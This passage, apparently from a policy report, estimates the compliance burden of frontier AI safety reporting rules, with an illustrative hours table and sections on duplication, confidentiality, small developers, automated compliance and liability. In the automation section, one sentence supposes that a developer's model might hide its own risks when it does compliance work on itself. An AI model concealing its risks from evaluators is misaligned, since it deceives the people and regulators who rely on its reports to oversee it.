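2. Risk assessment (65%). Senior staff have to make and defend difficult judgements at every release, and regulators also want regular summaries of the risks from internal use.
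3. External reviews and compliance records (60%). Companies would do little of this voluntarily, and the quality management system was a large cost in The Future Society's estimate.
4. Safety mitigations and monitoring (55%). Most of the work is necessary anyway, but proving that every safeguard works on every route takes extra time.
5. Security (50%). This may be the most expensive part in total, but the laws probably add only a small share of the cost.
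6. Incidents (35%). Reporting costs little in a quiet year and could cost more than anything else in a bad one.

Capabilities and limits, the model description, and updates rank as the three least burdensome parts. There is about an 85% chance that all three belong in the bottom four, because staff can reuse most of the material from one release to the next. Forecasts are the main exception, since they could create high exposure even though they take little time to write.

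### Two releases a year and eight

The next table is an illustration that uses assumed hours for an imaginary large developer with two reportable incidents a year. The hours include safety work, writing and review that the developer would not do without the laws, but not exposure, which can't be measured in hours.

| Part of the file | Per release | Per quarter | Per incident | Yearly hours, two releases (rank) | Yearly hours, eight releases (rank) |
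|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and versions | 60 | 10 | – | 160 (9) | 520 (8) |
| Capabilities and limits | 80 | 40 | – | 320 (7) | 800 (6) |
| Risk assessment | 300 | 400 | – | 2,200 (1) | 4,000 (2) |
| Test results | 800 | 50 | – | 1,800 (3) | 6,600 (1) |
| Safety mitigations and monitoring | 150 | 250 | – | 1,300 (4) | 2,200 (4) |
| Security | 40 | 300 | – | 1,280 (5) | 1,520 (5) |
| External reviews and compliance records | 250 | 350 | – | 1,900 (2) | 3,400 (3) |
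| Incidents | – | 60 | 250 | 740 (6) | 740 (7) |
| Updates | 30 | 40 | – | 220 (8) | 400 (9) |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,500 | 250 | 9,920 | 20,180 |

At two releases a year, risk assessment takes the most hours because the quarterly work on internal use continues whether or not the developer releases anything. Test results rank third at that rate. They move into first at three releases a year, when they take 2,600 hours and risk assessment takes 2,500, and they are still first at eight.

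When the number of releases quadruples, total hours only double, because much of the work is done on a fixed schedule regardless of releases. The average per release falls from 4,960 hours to about 2,520. Releasing less often would therefore save this developer less time than it might expect.

The ranking at two releases a year depends heavily on the 800 hours assumed for tests. The Future Society's evaluation team for its largest model would work about 4,300 hours, although some of that might count as risk assessment. With that figure, tests would rank first even at one release a year.

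Other assumptions could reduce testing's lead at eight releases a year. If six of the eight models qualified for half the testing hours because they were no riskier than an earlier model, testing would take 4,200 hours, barely more than risk assessment. At two releases a year, eight incidents would take more hours than any other part.

The risk of leaking confidential information could cost more than all of this. At €100 an hour, 9,920 hours cost about €1 million. A 2% annual chance of a leak that cost the company €50 million would have the same expected cost. Nobody has published good estimates of the probability or the damage, so a company's claim that this risk is its biggest cost is hard to prove or refute.

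### Duplication

Companies have good reason to complain about duplication. The clearest evidence comes from a pilot of the Hiroshima reporting framework, a voluntary scheme that the OECD runs for the G7 countries. Fourteen organisations asked the OECD to merge repetitive questions to save time, according to its *Towards a Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). Only 20 organisations took part in the pilot, as Digital Policy Alert's *OECD members* reports. If one questionnaire can be repetitive, reporting to several governments is likely to be more so. SIIA (2024), another technology trade association, urged the Commerce Department to harmonise its requirements with those of other jurisdictions.

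Legislators have since removed some of the duplication by aligning New York's law with California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Governor Hochul's complaint that the original bill would have imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports, so a single federal report might one day be enough.

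Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use. This could save developers from filing the same report repeatedly, but only if other states accept the shared copy instead of asking for their own. It would also give more officials access to sensitive documents, so developers might do less writing and review but face a greater risk of disclosure.

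A developer can already reduce duplication by cross-referencing documents and using its system card as a transparency report, but this mainly saves writing time. If writing makes up a quarter of the hours in the illustration and reuse halves it, the developer with two releases saves 1,240 hours a year, or one eighth of the total. The developer still has to run the tests and give the EU the information that the states don't ask for.

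Regulators can also let companies confirm that nothing has changed. CCIA asked for this in 2024, although the Commerce Department had already said in its notice that companies with no changes could send a simple notification. The Chamber asked whether a company had to report the same computing cluster every quarter. Clearer drafting would have resolved both concerns without reducing what the government learned.

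### Secrecy

The trade associations also worried about how their members' information would be protected. The Chamber and CCIA asked for it to be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and CCIA wanted a safer way to submit notifications than email, which the department planned to use. Their concern was reasonable because the rule covered the security of model weights.

Confidentiality rules in California, New York and the EU now stop competitors from requesting developers' confidential reports, but hackers could still steal them. A regulator could reduce the risk of theft by inspecting the most sensitive records on the developer's premises and keeping only its conclusions, though its staff would find it harder to recheck the evidence later.

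### Small companies and open models

Fixed costs burden small companies more. The Future Society estimates that compliance takes a share of investment about 19 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest, partly because documentation and quality management cost the same for both.

But few small companies train models above the thresholds. The Future Society estimated that a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations requires a total investment of about €234 million, compared with about €1 million for compliance. Chips have improved since then, so a company could now reach the threshold for less, but it would still need a lot of money. The Commerce Department made the same argument in 2024, when it described all the companies above its much higher threshold as "well-resourced".

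The revenue threshold in the state laws also exempts smaller developers from writing a framework. The EU has no such threshold, but the Code of Practice in principle allows small companies to comply in simpler ways. A small developer could reasonably write shorter explanations and use standard templates, but it should not run weaker tests for severe risks, because a model is no less dangerous when its developer has little revenue.

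The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* objected that open-source projects often have no clear owner, so nobody may be able to report who possesses a model or how they protect it. This is a fair objection to questions about possession and protection, but it matters less for the most capable open models, because the company or institution that paid for the training can usually write the report.

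To make voluntary reporting easier, particularly for small and medium-sized companies, the OECD launched a second version of the Hiroshima framework on 28 May 2026 (OECD, 2026). The number of these companies that take part could provide some evidence of how much a simpler form helps.

### Having AI do the compliance work

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will make much of this work cheap. They expect AI systems to run automated evaluations, compile transparency reports, monitor for incidents and send disclosures to regulators. In an early example, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search its contractors' messages.

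O'Keefe and Frazier also propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation would take effect only once AI had reduced the cost of complying below a set level. This could help legislators who fear acting too early, and it would give small companies access to cheap compliance tools from the start. The two say they generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, so the idea may appeal to both sides.

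The main practical problem is that legislators can't set a sensible cost threshold if nobody knows what compliance costs now. Developers would also have an incentive to exaggerate their costs, or to avoid building tools that would bring the law into force. A trigger based on what independent testers could automate with publicly available models would be harder to manipulate.

Some costs would remain even if paperwork became cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger remaining costs than the law professor Paul Ohm, who predicts that AI will drive compliance costs close to zero. For a safety file, AI should help most with writing, searching logs and checking that documents agree. It can also run many tests, but the developer still has to pay for computing power and, in some trials, human participants. A person still has to take responsibility for the final judgement, and a leaked secret could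 still do harm however much of the work is automated.

Automation can also make the file less trustworthy. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that using a good compliance tool could count as evidence of compliance, but the tool's log can only show that a check ran, not that it was the right check. Using another company's model for part of the work would make it harder for the developer's model to hide its own risks, but the developer would have to share secrets with a competitor.

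### Possible savings from documentation

Good documentation may also save money. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that it can reduce a careful developer's legal liability and improve its access to insurance and finance. They cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers about the nuclear industry. They also argue that aviation's requirement to document software throughout the software's life has helped that industry innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability.

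O'Keefe and Frazier cite estimates that quality requirements account for 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel. Much of that money pays for proof that ordinary materials meet a special standard. AI developers could face similar costs if regulators demanded extensive evidence for minor claims as well as important ones.

Records can also increase liability. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American court decision about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court still found the owners negligent because a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. An AI developer whose file shows that it considered a cheap safeguard and rejected it might face the same argument. The file would help the developer only if it also recorded a good reason for rejecting the safeguard.

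There is some evidence that documentation has benefits inside companies. According to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, organisations that submitted Hiroshima reports said the process had several internal benefits. These organisations volunteered, so they were probably more likely than others to find it useful. Kierans and colleagues argue mainly by analogy with other industries. An insurer could provide stronger evidence by publishing how much it reduces a developer's premium for a well-documented model.
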